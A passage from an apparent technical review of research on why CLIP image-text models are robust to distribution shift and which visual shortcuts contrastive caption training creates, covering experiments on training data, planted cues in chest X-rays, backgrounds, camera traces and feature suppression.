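The result also helps explain why OpenAI's linear classifier lost most of CLIP's advantage. A classifier trained on labels from varied YFCC images was about as robust as CLIP, whereas one trained on ImageNet's labels was not. This suggests that robustness depends on which images the classifier learns from, and that text prompts are not essential. The wording of prompts also seems unimportant. Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred tests with different templates and class names, some with random words around the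 name. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. On most datasets, replacing some of the model's answers with random guesses had much the same effect.

As a further check on the loss, Fang and colleagues tested SimCLR and other image-only contrastive methods trained on ImageNet. These models had little or no effective robustness. But the experiments do not rule out that varied images and contrastive training work only in combination. They also trained a classifier on YFCC labels without the SimCLR stage, which would test this, but its accuracy was too low for a useful comparison with CLIP.

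*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* concludes that CLIP is robust mainly because its training distribution is more diverse, and that language helps indirectly. To build a labelled dataset, people have to agree on a list of classes and apply it consistently to every image. Web images often come with text already, so developers can train on a much wider range of them. Even the classifier in the YFCC experiment used labels taken from titles and descriptions. On this account, captions make it practical to include cows on beaches in the training data, but a network trained on the same pictures with suitable labels would be just as robust.

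However, YFCC and ImageNet differ in subjects, the proportion of each subject and style, as well as in variety. The experiments show that the choice of images matters a great deal, but not which property of the images is responsible.

### When captions help

In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about language, partly because they measured whether captions produce representations that are more useful for new tasks than those from images alone. Fang and colleagues instead measured whether captions make a model more robust than other models of the same accuracy.

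The researchers compared CLIP with SimCLR because the two methods differ mainly in whether the network matches an image with a caption or with an altered copy. They used the same images, the same ResNet-50 encoder and the same random alterations of the input images for both. CLIP's average accuracy on new tasks was 10% lower with its usual training, which only resizes and crops images. They then froze each encoder and trained linear classifiers for twelve tasks, such as recognising aircraft, flowers and textures.

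The table gives average percentage accuracy on these tasks. The generated captions come from BLIP, a model that describes images. When an image had five captions, training used one chosen at random each time.

| Training images | Images only | One original caption | One generated caption | Five captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, about 120,000 | 56.0 | 57.5 | not tested | 61.3 (written by people) |
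| Conceptual Captions, 100,000 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 53.7 | 57.8 (generated) |
| YFCC, 100,000 | 55.5 | 34.7 | 54.8 | 58.8 (generated) |

The image-only results are almost the same for all three collections, but the value of captions varies widely. MSCOCO's captions come from paid annotators instructed to describe the important parts of each picture. YFCC's are whatever Flickr users wrote, and people rarely state what anyone can see in the photograph. With 100,000 images, training with YFCC's captions gave far worse results than training on the images alone. Replacing the captions with descriptions generated by BLIP recovered almost all of the loss, which shows that the text, not the pictures, was the problem. However, BLIP had already learned from other captioned images, so some of the gain may come from that additional data.

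A larger dataset can partly compensate for poor captions. Captions started to help above roughly 50,000 images for MSCOCO, 200,000 for Conceptual Captions and 500,000 for YFCC. Above those sizes, giving SimCLR more images did not close the gap with the model trained on captions.

Santurkar and colleagues also examined caption consistency by generating simple captions from MSCOCO's object labels. Captions that named every object in the picture, always using the same word for each kind of object, gave an average accuracy of 59.2%, higher than a single human caption per image. Accuracy fell to 57.7% when the captions left out some objects and to 56.6% when they also switched between synonyms. Human captions were better only when the network could learn from several per image. They seem to contain useful information beyond the names of objects, but the network needs more than one caption per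 image to extract it.

These findings are compatible with Fang and colleagues' results, because a representation can be better for many tasks without being more robust at a given level of accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues also trained a new classifier for each task, and their tests did not reverse or remove any cue that the classifier might rely on. But the findings suggest that language is unlikely to help when the text comes from Flickr, as it did in both of Fang and colleagues' main experiments.

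### Removing test-like images

If the choice of images explains CLIP's robustness, it may be because the training data resemble the test sets. ImageNet-Sketch uses sketches because ImageNet consists mostly of photographs. But the web contains many sketches, so the test may not be out-of-distribution for a model trained on web images. OpenAI's researchers searched CLIP's training data for copies of test images and found that they rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, but the search covered only near-identical images.

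Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the broader explanation by removing similar images and training CLIP again. They used LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web, after reducing it to about 200 million by removing duplicates. They also added ImageNet's training images, so that both datasets would have the same closest matches to the test set after pruning. The procedure for ImageNet-Sketch was as follows:

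1. Measure the similarity between images as the cosine between their representations in an existing CLIP model.
2. For each test sketch, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
3. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to the test sketch than that ImageNet image is.
4. Train a new CLIP model on the rest.

Similarity mattered somewhat. A CLIP model trained on the unpruned collection recognised 69% of the sketches that had near-copies in the training data, but only 35% of those with no close match. Yet removing 8.3 million similar images reduced accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet score, 68.3%, would be expected to reach roughly 14%. Removing similar images made almost no difference on ObjectNet.

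Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the scale and diversity of the data must help CLIP learn features that generalise better. They also pointed out a gap in their test. Many sketches of things other than dogs were still in the training data, so the model might recognise a sketch of a dog by combining what it learned from those sketches with what it learned from photographs of dogs.

### Removing a whole visual style

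A second study from the same group, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), closed this gap and reached a different conclusion. The researchers tried to remove every rendition from LAION, including sketches, paintings and clip art. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They set the classifiers to be strict and left out doubtful cases such as collages. This produced sets of 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. Using the classifiers, they also found that at least 6.4% of the first study's pruned data, about 11 million images, were renditions.

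The researchers then trained CLIP models on sets of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

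Without renditions in training, accuracy on most rendition tests fell to about 0.4 times that of a model trained on a random sample of the same size. The ratio was similar for training sets of between 4 and 57 million images. The photographs-only set also lacks collages and other ambiguous images, which might have explained the loss. The middle row of the table shows a control for this, in which replacing some of the photographs with renditions was enough to restore the accuracy.

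Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise from photographs to sketches therefore came from having seen sketches in training. This explanation fits an earlier finding by OpenAI's researchers that CLIP recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard test, fewer than a simple classifier that works directly on pixels. They found almost no images resembling these digits in CLIP's training data.

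This changes what the 2021 result implies about shortcuts. A network that learns from both photographs and sketches of dogs cannot rely on fur alone, because the sketches have none. Its success with new sketches is useful, but it may come from a second set of cues learned for drawings, so it does not show that the network has learned a rule based on shape that would also work in a style absent from its training data.

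This explanation does not account for all of CLIP's robustness. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of photographs chosen because an ImageNet model misclassified them, the model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as one trained on the full collection. Training on a wide range of photographs seems to help with unusual ones. It also helped a little with renditions, since models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions in their training data to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

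In both studies, all the models trained on LAION used captions and CLIP's loss. Keeping these the same makes the effect of the images clear, but it doesn't show whether training with labels or on images alone would have worked as well on the same data. Removing an image also removes its caption, so the drop in accuracy on renditions could be partly due to losing phrases such as "a sketch of a dog".

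### Image-only training on the same data

Two comparisons from 2025 trained networks on the same images with and without text. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP with DINO, an image-only method that learns from the relations between altered versions of the same image. They trained both from scratch on 10 million web images, with the same architecture and number of passes, and then trained linear classifiers on the frozen representations.

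| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (a newer test set for the same classes) | 82.8% | 86.0% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |

Language made no difference to the drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, as CLIP and DINO both lost about 13 points. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, CLIP lost slightly more than DINO. Liu and colleagues see these results as agreeing with Fang and colleagues' conclusion. Captions helped much more with telling apart car models and bird species, though not flowers.

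Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of images that one model represented as similar and the other as different. CLIP tended to group images by the type of object or by words printed in them, while DINO was more sensitive to colour and style. The accuracy figures do not show that CLIP's lower sensitivity to colour made it more robust, but the tests may be too mild to reveal such a benefit. ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 closely imitate the original test sets and do not contain sketches or misleading backgrounds. The method also requires training a classifier on labels from the original dataset, a step that removed most of CLIP's advantage in OpenAI's tests.

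Ten million images is also small by the standards of current image-text models. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and a newer version of DINO on the same 2 billion web images, with networks of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They connected each frozen encoder to a language model and tested the combination on 16 sets of questions about pictures. CLIP stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters, while DINO, which learns from images alone, kept improving and had a higher average score from 5 billion upwards.

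At 2 billion parameters, CLIP was still ahead of the image-only model, averaging 53.0% to its 50.8%. CLIP's lead came mainly from questions about charts and printed text, where it scored 36.1% and the image-only model 26.8%. Fan and colleagues then trained the image-only model on just the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents, repeating them to keep the amount of training the same. Its score on those questions rose to 40.4% and its average to 53.7%, both higher than CLIP's, even though it had trained without captions.

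Language still contributed to this result, because an image-language model selected the images containing charts and documents, and the question-answering stage used a language model. The experiment isolates only the effect of captions on training the image encoder. Fan and colleagues also mainly tested question answering and standard vision tasks, and did not compare the encoders under distribution shift.

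## Do image-text models ignore a known shortcut?

In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) planted a shortcut in chest X-rays by stamping them with symbols that correlated with the diagnoses. They then trained one network on diagnostic labels and another to match X-rays with radiologists' reports. They expected the second network to rely less on the symbols because the reports don't mention them.

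### Symbols on chest X-rays

The training images came from a collection of 227,835 X-rays labeled for five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Each condition had its own symbol. Palepu and Beam left about 10% of the images unstamped. They stamped 81% with the symbols of every condition the patient had, and the other 9% with the symbols of every condition the patient did not have. Each symbol therefore appeared on 81% of the X-rays that showed its condition and 9% of those that did not.

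Both networks used a ResNet-50 image encoder pretrained on ImageNet. The CLIP-style model also had a text encoder pretrained on radiology reports, and training changed only that encoder's last layer. To diagnose a condition zero-shot, this model compared an X-ray with the average representation of 50 reports on patients who had only that condition.

Palepu and Beam tested the networks on 234 X-rays from a different collection, CheXpert. They used the clean images first, then put the symbol on only the images that showed the condition, and then on only the images that did not. They also fine-tuned both networks on a random 1% of CheXpert's training images, without symbols, and repeated the tests. The table gives the AUC, the measure from the pneumonia study, averaged over the five conditions. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the network ranked every patient without the condition above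 every patient with it.

| Network trained on stamped X-rays | No symbols | Symbols agree | Symbols reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, before fine-tuning | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| CLIP-style, before fine-tuning | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Labels, after fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP-style, after fine-tuning | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

Before fine-tuning, the label-trained network almost always followed the symbols. The CLIP-style model did somewhat better with reversed symbols, but its AUC of 0.165 means it still ranked about five in six pairs wrongly. The large difference appeared only after fine-tuning on clean images, which barely changed the label-trained network's AUC but raised the CLIP-style model's to 0.648.

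As a control, Palepu and Beam trained both kinds of network on X-rays without symbols. Adding symbols to the test images then made little difference to either. In this control, the fine-tuned CLIP-style model had a lower AUC on clean images than the label-trained network (0.812 versus 0.867), although Palepu and Beam describe the two as comparable.

### Did the reports make the difference?

The reports do not mention the symbols, but they do mention the diagnoses that the symbols predict. If an X-ray carries the symbol for fluid around the lungs, its report probably mentions fluid, so recognising the symbol helps the model pick the right report from the batch. Training on the reports therefore does not fully protect against the shortcut, and the AUC of 0.165 confirms that the CLIP-style model learned it.

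Reports could still reduce the model's reliance on the symbols through what Xue and colleagues called intra-class contrasting. When two patients have the same diagnoses, the symbols do not distinguish their reports, so the model has to use something else in each X-ray to match it to the right report. Palepu and Beam likewise suggest that a detailed report weakens the association between symbol and target.

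However, part of the CLIP-style model's advantage could come from an image-only term that the other loss lacked, rather than from the text. Palepu and Beam made two altered copies of each X-ray, for example by cropping and blurring it, and also trained the CLIP-style model to match these copies with each other.

A more serious problem is that only the CLIP-style model got a new output layer for fine-tuning. It had no layer for predicting diagnoses, so Palepu and Beam added one, while the label-trained network kept its old layer, which had learned to turn symbols into diagnoses. Fine-tuning on clean images would hardly change the connections from symbol detectors to diagnoses, because they contribute almost nothing to the output when no symbol is present. The new layer had never learned such connections and could not learn them from clean images. Replacing the output layer might therefore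 have improved the label-trained network too, especially as later work has often improved robustness by retraining only the last layer. Palepu and Beam do not report this control, and without it the difference between 0.012 and 0.648 cannot be attributed to the reports.

The comparison before fine-tuning avoids this problem and suggests a smaller effect. Reversing the symbols lowered AUC by 0.999 for the label-trained network (from 1.000 to 0.001) and by 0.781 for the CLIP-style model. The comparison is still imperfect because the label-trained network made its diagnoses using an output layer, while the CLIP-style model used reports.

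Palepu and Beam also mapped which pixels influenced each network's answers. The label-trained network's maps changed drastically when a symbol was present, while the CLIP-style model's maps stayed similar. This is consistent with the AUCs, but they caution that similar maps do not establish that a model uses clinically relevant features. They acknowledge that the association they created was probably stronger than those in typical datasets. They expect their findings to apply to weaker associations, but did not vary the strength.

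### Birds on the wrong background

A model may learn a shortcut from web images before researchers deliberately add one to its training data. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water. It tested the models zero-shot, so they had not learned the link between birds and backgrounds from the Waterbirds training images.

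| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, 400 million pairs | 88.3% | 70.1% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| CLIP retrained on 12 million pairs | 80.2% | 48.1% | 38.8% | 71.7% |
| CLIPpy, 12 million pairs | 76.9% | 74.9% | 80.0% | 84.1% |

The accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP fell by 18.2 and 8.6 percentage points on the two kinds of bird when the background didn't match the bird. A general preference for one of the two answers could not cause both drops, so CLIP was using the background. It still often recognised the bird despite a mismatched background, with a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%.

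CLIPpy is a version of CLIP that Ranasinghe and colleagues modified to locate objects better. They kept the contrastive loss but started from encoders trained in other ways, including an image encoder trained without text. They also replaced CLIP's summary of the whole image with the highest value of each feature across all locations. With the same 12 million training pairs, these changes reduced the drop on waterbirds from 32.1 points to 2.0. Reliance on the background can therefore be greatly reduced without changing the cross-modal loss.

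The size of this improvement is uncertain because the classification procedure favoured CLIPpy. Ranasinghe and colleagues labelled each location in the image, discarded the locations that looked like background, and used the rest to choose between waterbird and landbird. They did this to use CLIPpy's ability to locate objects, which ordinary CLIP largely lacks. The results also varied substantially with the wording of the prompts.

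### Animals on backgrounds that CLIP finds difficult

Waterbirds consists of pasted images. Wang and colleagues wanted a test with natural photographs that would reveal shortcuts from CLIP's own training data. They argued that most existing tests targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet models, and built a dataset called CounterAnimal as follows:

1. They downloaded photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a website where people record sightings of wildlife, and removed unclear ones.
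2. They labelled each photograph by its background, such as snow, grass or sky.
3. They tested a CLIP model on every combination of animal and background. This was ViT-B/32, a small vision transformer, trained on 400 million pairs from LAION.
4. They kept animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. Photographs with the best background became the "easy" group and those with the worst became the "hard" group.

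The resulting dataset contains 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The CLIP model used for the selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

The table compares some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested. DataComp is a filtered collection of web images with captions.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
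|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for the selection) | LAION, 400 million | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet labels | 73.4% | 56.1% | 17.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
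| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

All of the CLIP models did worse on the hard group, so the group is not hard only for the model used to select it. Wang and colleagues fitted a trend line to each family and concluded that ImageNet models are more robust on this test, but the size of the difference varies. Among models scoring about 73% on the easy group, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 did as well on the hard group as VGG-11, an older ImageNet network. Among those scoring about 85%, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was nearly 5 points behind an ImageNet model on the hard group. Larger CLIP models tended to lose less accuracy between the two groups, as did those trained on carefully filtered data. Adding more training images did not reliably help.

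### Does the selection disadvantage CLIP?

The selection exaggerates the drop for the model used to make it. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% on every background and each group contains 150 photographs. Its measured accuracy on a group then has a standard deviation of 3.7 points. With three backgrounds, the best and worst results would differ by about 6 points on average, enough to pass the threshold even if the background has no effect. Chance differences of this size are too small to explain drops of 15 to 30 points, but they may contribute to them. Wang and colleagues excluded both the selection model's architecture and its training data when they studied the effects of scale.

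The selection also biases the comparison with ImageNet models. If the two families relied on backgrounds equally but had trouble with different ones, choosing the backgrounds that confuse a CLIP model would make CLIP look less robust. Wang and colleagues deliberately selected for CLIP's errors to expose its shortcuts. Earlier tests, such as the collection of photographs chosen because an ImageNet model misclassified them, have the opposite bias. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP models share certain weaknesses, but not that they generally rely on shortcuts more than ImageNet models do.

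Later work has questioned whether the background causes the drops. Photographs with different backgrounds often differ in other ways. A vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and may be partly hidden. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with and without OCCAM, a method that isolates the object from its surroundings. For two of the models, the gap between the easy and hard groups stayed at around 10% and 6%, so relying on the background cannot be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors on CounterAnimal mainly to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture and confusion between similar species. It introduces COVAR, a benchmark that systematically varies such factors for each kind of object.

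### Theory and coloured backgrounds

Wang and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect shortcuts. Their model resembles Xue and colleagues' first setting but includes a larger shortcut feature. The core feature has an average size of 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, and the shortcut has size $\mu$. If the shortcut is almost perfectly predictive and contains almost no noise, their bound on zero-shot accuracy for examples where the two features conflict becomes

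$$\text{accuracy}\le \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2+2-2\mu}{\sigma(1+\sigma^2)}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. For $\sigma=1$, the theorem applies when $\mu$ is at least 1.5. At that value, accuracy can be no better than 50%, and at $\mu=2$ it is at most 31%. Setting $\mu=1$ in the same expression gives 69%, the figure from Xue and colleagues' model, in which the two features are equally large. The two theories therefore agree on the effect of the loss in this case and differ mainly in how prominent they assume the shortcut to be. Wang and colleagues' theorem also bounds only CLIP's accuracy, so it does not establish that training on labels would do as well.

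Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on images of nine kinds of object with coloured backgrounds, using either CLIP's loss or class labels. In training, each class appeared on its own colour 80% of the time. The test images paired classes with other colours. CLIP's loss gave no meaningful advantage over labels, whether the captions named only the object or also the colour. Replacing the text encoder with an ideal one did not help.

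This seems to conflict with Palepu and Beam's result, but the two studies used very different text, which could explain the difference. Wang and colleagues' captions gave only the class name, with or without the background colour, and Xue and colleagues' theory predicts no advantage from such captions. Palepu and Beam used radiology reports, which vary much more between patients with the same diagnosis. No experiment has tested both kinds of text with the same planted cue.

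### Traces of the camera

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that image-text models encode information about the camera that took a picture, even though captions almost never mention it. They tested 47 encoders, freezing each one and training a linear classifier on its representations to predict technical details of the picture. These included the camera and its settings, as well as later processing such as sharpening or JPEG compression, which shrinks an image file by discarding fine detail.

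The encoders were trained in one of three ways: to classify images using ImageNet labels, to match altered copies of images without text, or to match images with text. The image-text encoders generally retained the most information about how an image had been processed, and the image-only encoders the least. On ImageNet pictures, the compression setting could be predicted from image-text encoders with more than 80% accuracy, against 17% by chance. In the camera-maker test, Ramos and colleagues covered 95% of each photograph so that its subject would not indicate the maker. Accuracy across nine makers still exceeded 20% for all image-text encoders and 30% for some, against 11% by chance. Not all label-trained encoders reached 20%, and no image-only encoder exceeded 30%.

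To test whether these traces affect an encoder's answers, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph of a pair, an encoder had to find the other among many pictures of different things. Every encoder did worse when the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the first photograph, and the drop was largest for image-text encoders. An image-text encoder that was almost perfect when the wrong pictures came from the other type of camera could fall below 85% when they came from the same type.

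Compression had a similar effect on classification. Accuracy fell when pictures of the wrong classes had the same compression as the test image and pictures of the right class did not. Accuracy was usually only slightly lower with randomly assigned compression settings than with uniform compression. A trace therefore lowers accuracy most when it correlates with the class.

### Is the caption loss responsible for the traces?

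Image-only methods usually distort colours and blur images during training, which removes some traces of the camera, while CLIP's usual training does not. Ramos and colleagues therefore trained CLIP models on 15 million Flickr images with and without such alterations. The alterations greatly reduced the traces of processing and their effect on classification. They also weakened traces of the camera, but less consistently. Much of the difference between the training objectives may thus come from these alterations. They cannot be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, an image-text model trained without strong alterations, also retains less information about compression than other image-text models.

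Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, traced the problem to correlations in the training data. They sorted the captions of about 40 million LAION images with camera records into 6,238 topics and found that typical camera settings differed between topics. Photographs of football, for example, tended to be taken with longer lenses than photographs of plots of land. A camera trace can therefore help match an image with its caption even though the caption does not mention the camera.

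To test whether such correlations matter, Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million images and trained models on each with CLIP's loss. The association between topic and camera settings in the three sets was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest correlation consistently led to the most interference from camera type, and the weakest tended to lead to the least. A classifier's accuracy at predicting camera settings from the models' representations showed no clear pattern. The interference result is more important because it measures an effect on the task itself.

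They found the same mechanism with labels. In one experiment, they linked each ImageNet class to a compression setting and varied how often its images used that setting. A stronger link made ResNet-50 more sensitive to compression, and also to resizing and camera make, which they had not linked to the classes. With no link, the compression setting could be predicted from the network's representations barely better than chance. So a network trained on captions or labels can learn a trace that predicts them, and can leave the trace unused when it predicts nothing.

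Reducing camera traces can improve robustness more generally. When Stojnić and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with added colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey, its accuracy rose from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches and from 34.5% to 37.7% on artworks and other renditions. These changes may also have made the network rely less on colour, so the removal of camera traces may not explain the whole gain.

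### The comparison model and the classifier

How robust CLIP appears can also depend on which network it is compared with. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) measured how much accuracy fell when random noise was added to a background region in pictures of loggerhead turtles. The drop was 73.8 percentage points for ResNet-50, 53.8 for CLIP, 35.4 for EfficientNet-B7 and 30.8 for ViT-B/32. CLIP was much less sensitive than ResNet-50 but more sensitive than ViT-B/32, which has the same image architecture as the CLIP model in this test. These figures cover only one class.

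How a model turns its representation into an answer also affects its robustness. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images ranked by how strongly they contained the cues that usually accompany a class. It found that training a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen representations with ImageNet labels significantly reduced CLIP's effective robustness, as in OpenAI's own tests. *From What to How* (2025), an analysis of CLIP's components, also found zero-shot CLIP more robust to spurious visual cues than linear classifiers, though much less robust to ambiguous class names and printed words.

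## What shortcuts does matching images with text create?

Printed words can mislead CLIP because reading them helps it match images with captions. A network trained by matching can also fail to learn details it doesn't need for the match. If a caption mentions a red car but the rest of the caption is enough to identify the picture, training does little to teach the network the colour.

### When the loss stops teaching

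CLIP's contrastive loss depends on $p$, the probability that the model gives to the right caption among all the captions in the batch. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, calculate the gradient of this kind of loss. For an image with representation $v$ and a right caption with representation $v^+$, it is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v^+}=-(1-p)\,\frac{v}{\tau}$$

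where $\tau$ is the temperature. Training therefore pulls the caption's representation towards the image's with a force proportional to $1-p$. The total force pushing the wrong captions away is also proportional to $1-p$.

In the earlier batch of farm animals, the picture of a cow on grass had a similarity of 0.5 with its own caption and 0.3 with the other two, so $1-p$ was 0.21. If training widens the gap in similarity from 0.2 to 0.6, $p$ rises to 0.995 and the gradient shrinks to about a fortieth of its former size. The gradient shrinks by the same amount whether the model widened the gap using the animal, the scenery or a printed word. The network then learns almost nothing more from the picture until it appears in a batch with a caption that is easier to confuse with its own. This is the same effect as gradient starvation, except that the other examples in the batch determine when it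 starts.

Robinson and colleagues call the result feature suppression. An encoder suppresses a feature if its representations have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. They prove that, with unlimited wrong examples and uniformly distributed features, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it suppresses a given feature or preserves it. An encoder may therefore suppress a feature even after perfect training, although the proof does not establish which kind of encoder training will find.

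SigLIP, a newer image-text model, uses a different loss that classifies each image-caption pair separately as matching or not. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) writes this loss as the logarithm of a sigmoid function. The gradient for a pair also approaches zero as the model becomes confident about that pair, so changing the loss does not remove the problem.

### What a single caption leaves out

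Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, describe the missing details in terms of mutual information. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. A representation $z$ of an image $x_I$ is sufficient for a caption $x_C$ if

$$I(z;x_C)=I(x_I;x_C)$$

so that $z$ contains everything the image reveals about the caption. It is minimally sufficient if no other sufficient representation contains less information about the image.

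Bleeker and colleagues use the example of a picture with two captions, "a couple of boats and a red car" and "a couple of boats and car on a street". The table lists what a minimally sufficient representation keeps for each caption, and what a representation needs to be sufficient for both. They call a representation that is sufficient for both captions task-optimal.

| Detail in the picture | Minimal for the "red car" caption | Minimal for the "street" caption | Needed for both captions |
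|---|---|---|---|
| Boats and a car | kept | kept | yes |
| The car is red | kept | lost | yes |
| The car is on a street | lost | kept | yes |
| Details in neither caption | lost | lost | no |

Bleeker and colleagues state a theorem that contrastive training with several captions per image yields minimally sufficient representations, which are never task-optimal. Their explanation assumes that each training step makes the encoder minimally sufficient for the current caption. But they acknowledge that the loss has no term that penalises extra detail. Training also uses all of an image's captions in turn, and an encoder that kept both the colour and the street could match both captions well. The argument therefore supports the claim that the loss permits such omissions better than the claim that it forces them.

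### Meaningless numbers

To measure suppression directly, Bleeker and colleagues gave each image a unique number, which they laid over the image in handwritten digits and added to the end of its captions. The number is unrelated to the scene, but it is enough to match every pair. In the terms used earlier, it is a nuisance perfectly correlated across the modalities.

They fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained VSE++, a much smaller image-text model, from scratch. The data came from MSCOCO and Flickr30k, two collections with five captions per image. Both models matched images and captions perfectly when the test data contained numbers. Without numbers, VSE++ failed almost completely. On Flickr30k, it ranked a correct caption first for 0.1% of images, compared with 52.6% after ordinary training. For CLIP, that figure fell from 86.9% to 57.2%, and its overall retrieval score was lower than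 before fine-tuning.

Two controls support this interpretation. Adding numbers to only the images or only the captions did little or no harm, so the harm did not come simply from digits covering important parts of the picture. Bleeker and colleagues also varied how many different numbers they used. The more numbers there were, the fewer pairs in a batch shared one, and the worse the models did when tested without numbers. Giving every pair the same number had no effect on CLIP.

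VSE++ captured less than even a minimal sufficient representation would. A representation sufficient for the captions would still include information about the boats and the car, but VSE++ learned almost nothing except the number. The experiment shows that suppression can be this severe, but the result may not be typical, because natural captions rarely contain a unique code that is also visible in the image.

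### Harder comparisons

An obvious response is to make the wrong answers harder to rule out. Robinson and colleagues tested this on images alone, training networks to match altered copies of the same picture. Their artificial pictures varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each. They made matching harder either by lowering the temperature, which gives more weight to the wrong answers most similar to the picture being matched, or by choosing wrong answers that were more similar to it.

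With easy comparisons, the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture badly. With hard comparisons, the pattern reversed. If all the pictures in a comparison are red, colour doesn't help find the match, so the encoder has to use something else and gains nothing by representing colour. Robinson and colleagues prove that if the right match and all the wrong ones share a feature, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature.

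Across 33 encoders trained with different settings, those with a lower loss tended to be better at colour but worse at shape and texture, so a lower loss did not guarantee a better representation.

### Two partial remedies

Robinson and colleagues designed implicit feature modification to avoid this trade-off. It changes the representations of the images, rather than the images themselves, in the direction that makes matching hardest. In effect, it subtracts a small amount $\varepsilon$ from the similarity of the right pair and adds $\varepsilon$ to the similarity of each wrong pair. Training then minimises the average of the ordinary loss and the loss from these modified similarities, so the original features remain useful.

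In the farm-animal batch, a gap of 0.6 left $1-p$ at 0.005. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the gap shrinks to 0.4 and $1-p$ rises to 0.035. The gradient from the modified loss is about seven times as large, so it pushes the network harder to learn further differences between the pictures.

In latent target decoding, a decoder takes a caption's representation and is trained to reproduce the representation that Sentence-BERT, a separate language model, gives to the same caption. If the caption encoder kept only the number, the decoder could not reproduce the rest of the caption's meaning. Developers can add the reconstruction error to the contrastive loss or require it to stay below a fixed limit. The image encoder receives no such target, so it benefits only through matching images with captions.

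Bleeker and colleagues tested both remedies with the numbered pairs. The table gives the percentage of images for which each model ranked a correct caption first, on test data without numbers. The first two columns come from the experiments on latent target decoding. The repeated baselines for the other remedy differed by less than one point.

| Model and data | Ordinary training | Numbers added | Numbers and latent target decoding | Numbers and implicit feature modification |
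|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 86.9 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 73.8 |
| CLIP, MSCOCO | 63.8 | 13.6 | 18.9 | 23.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 52.6 | 0.1 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
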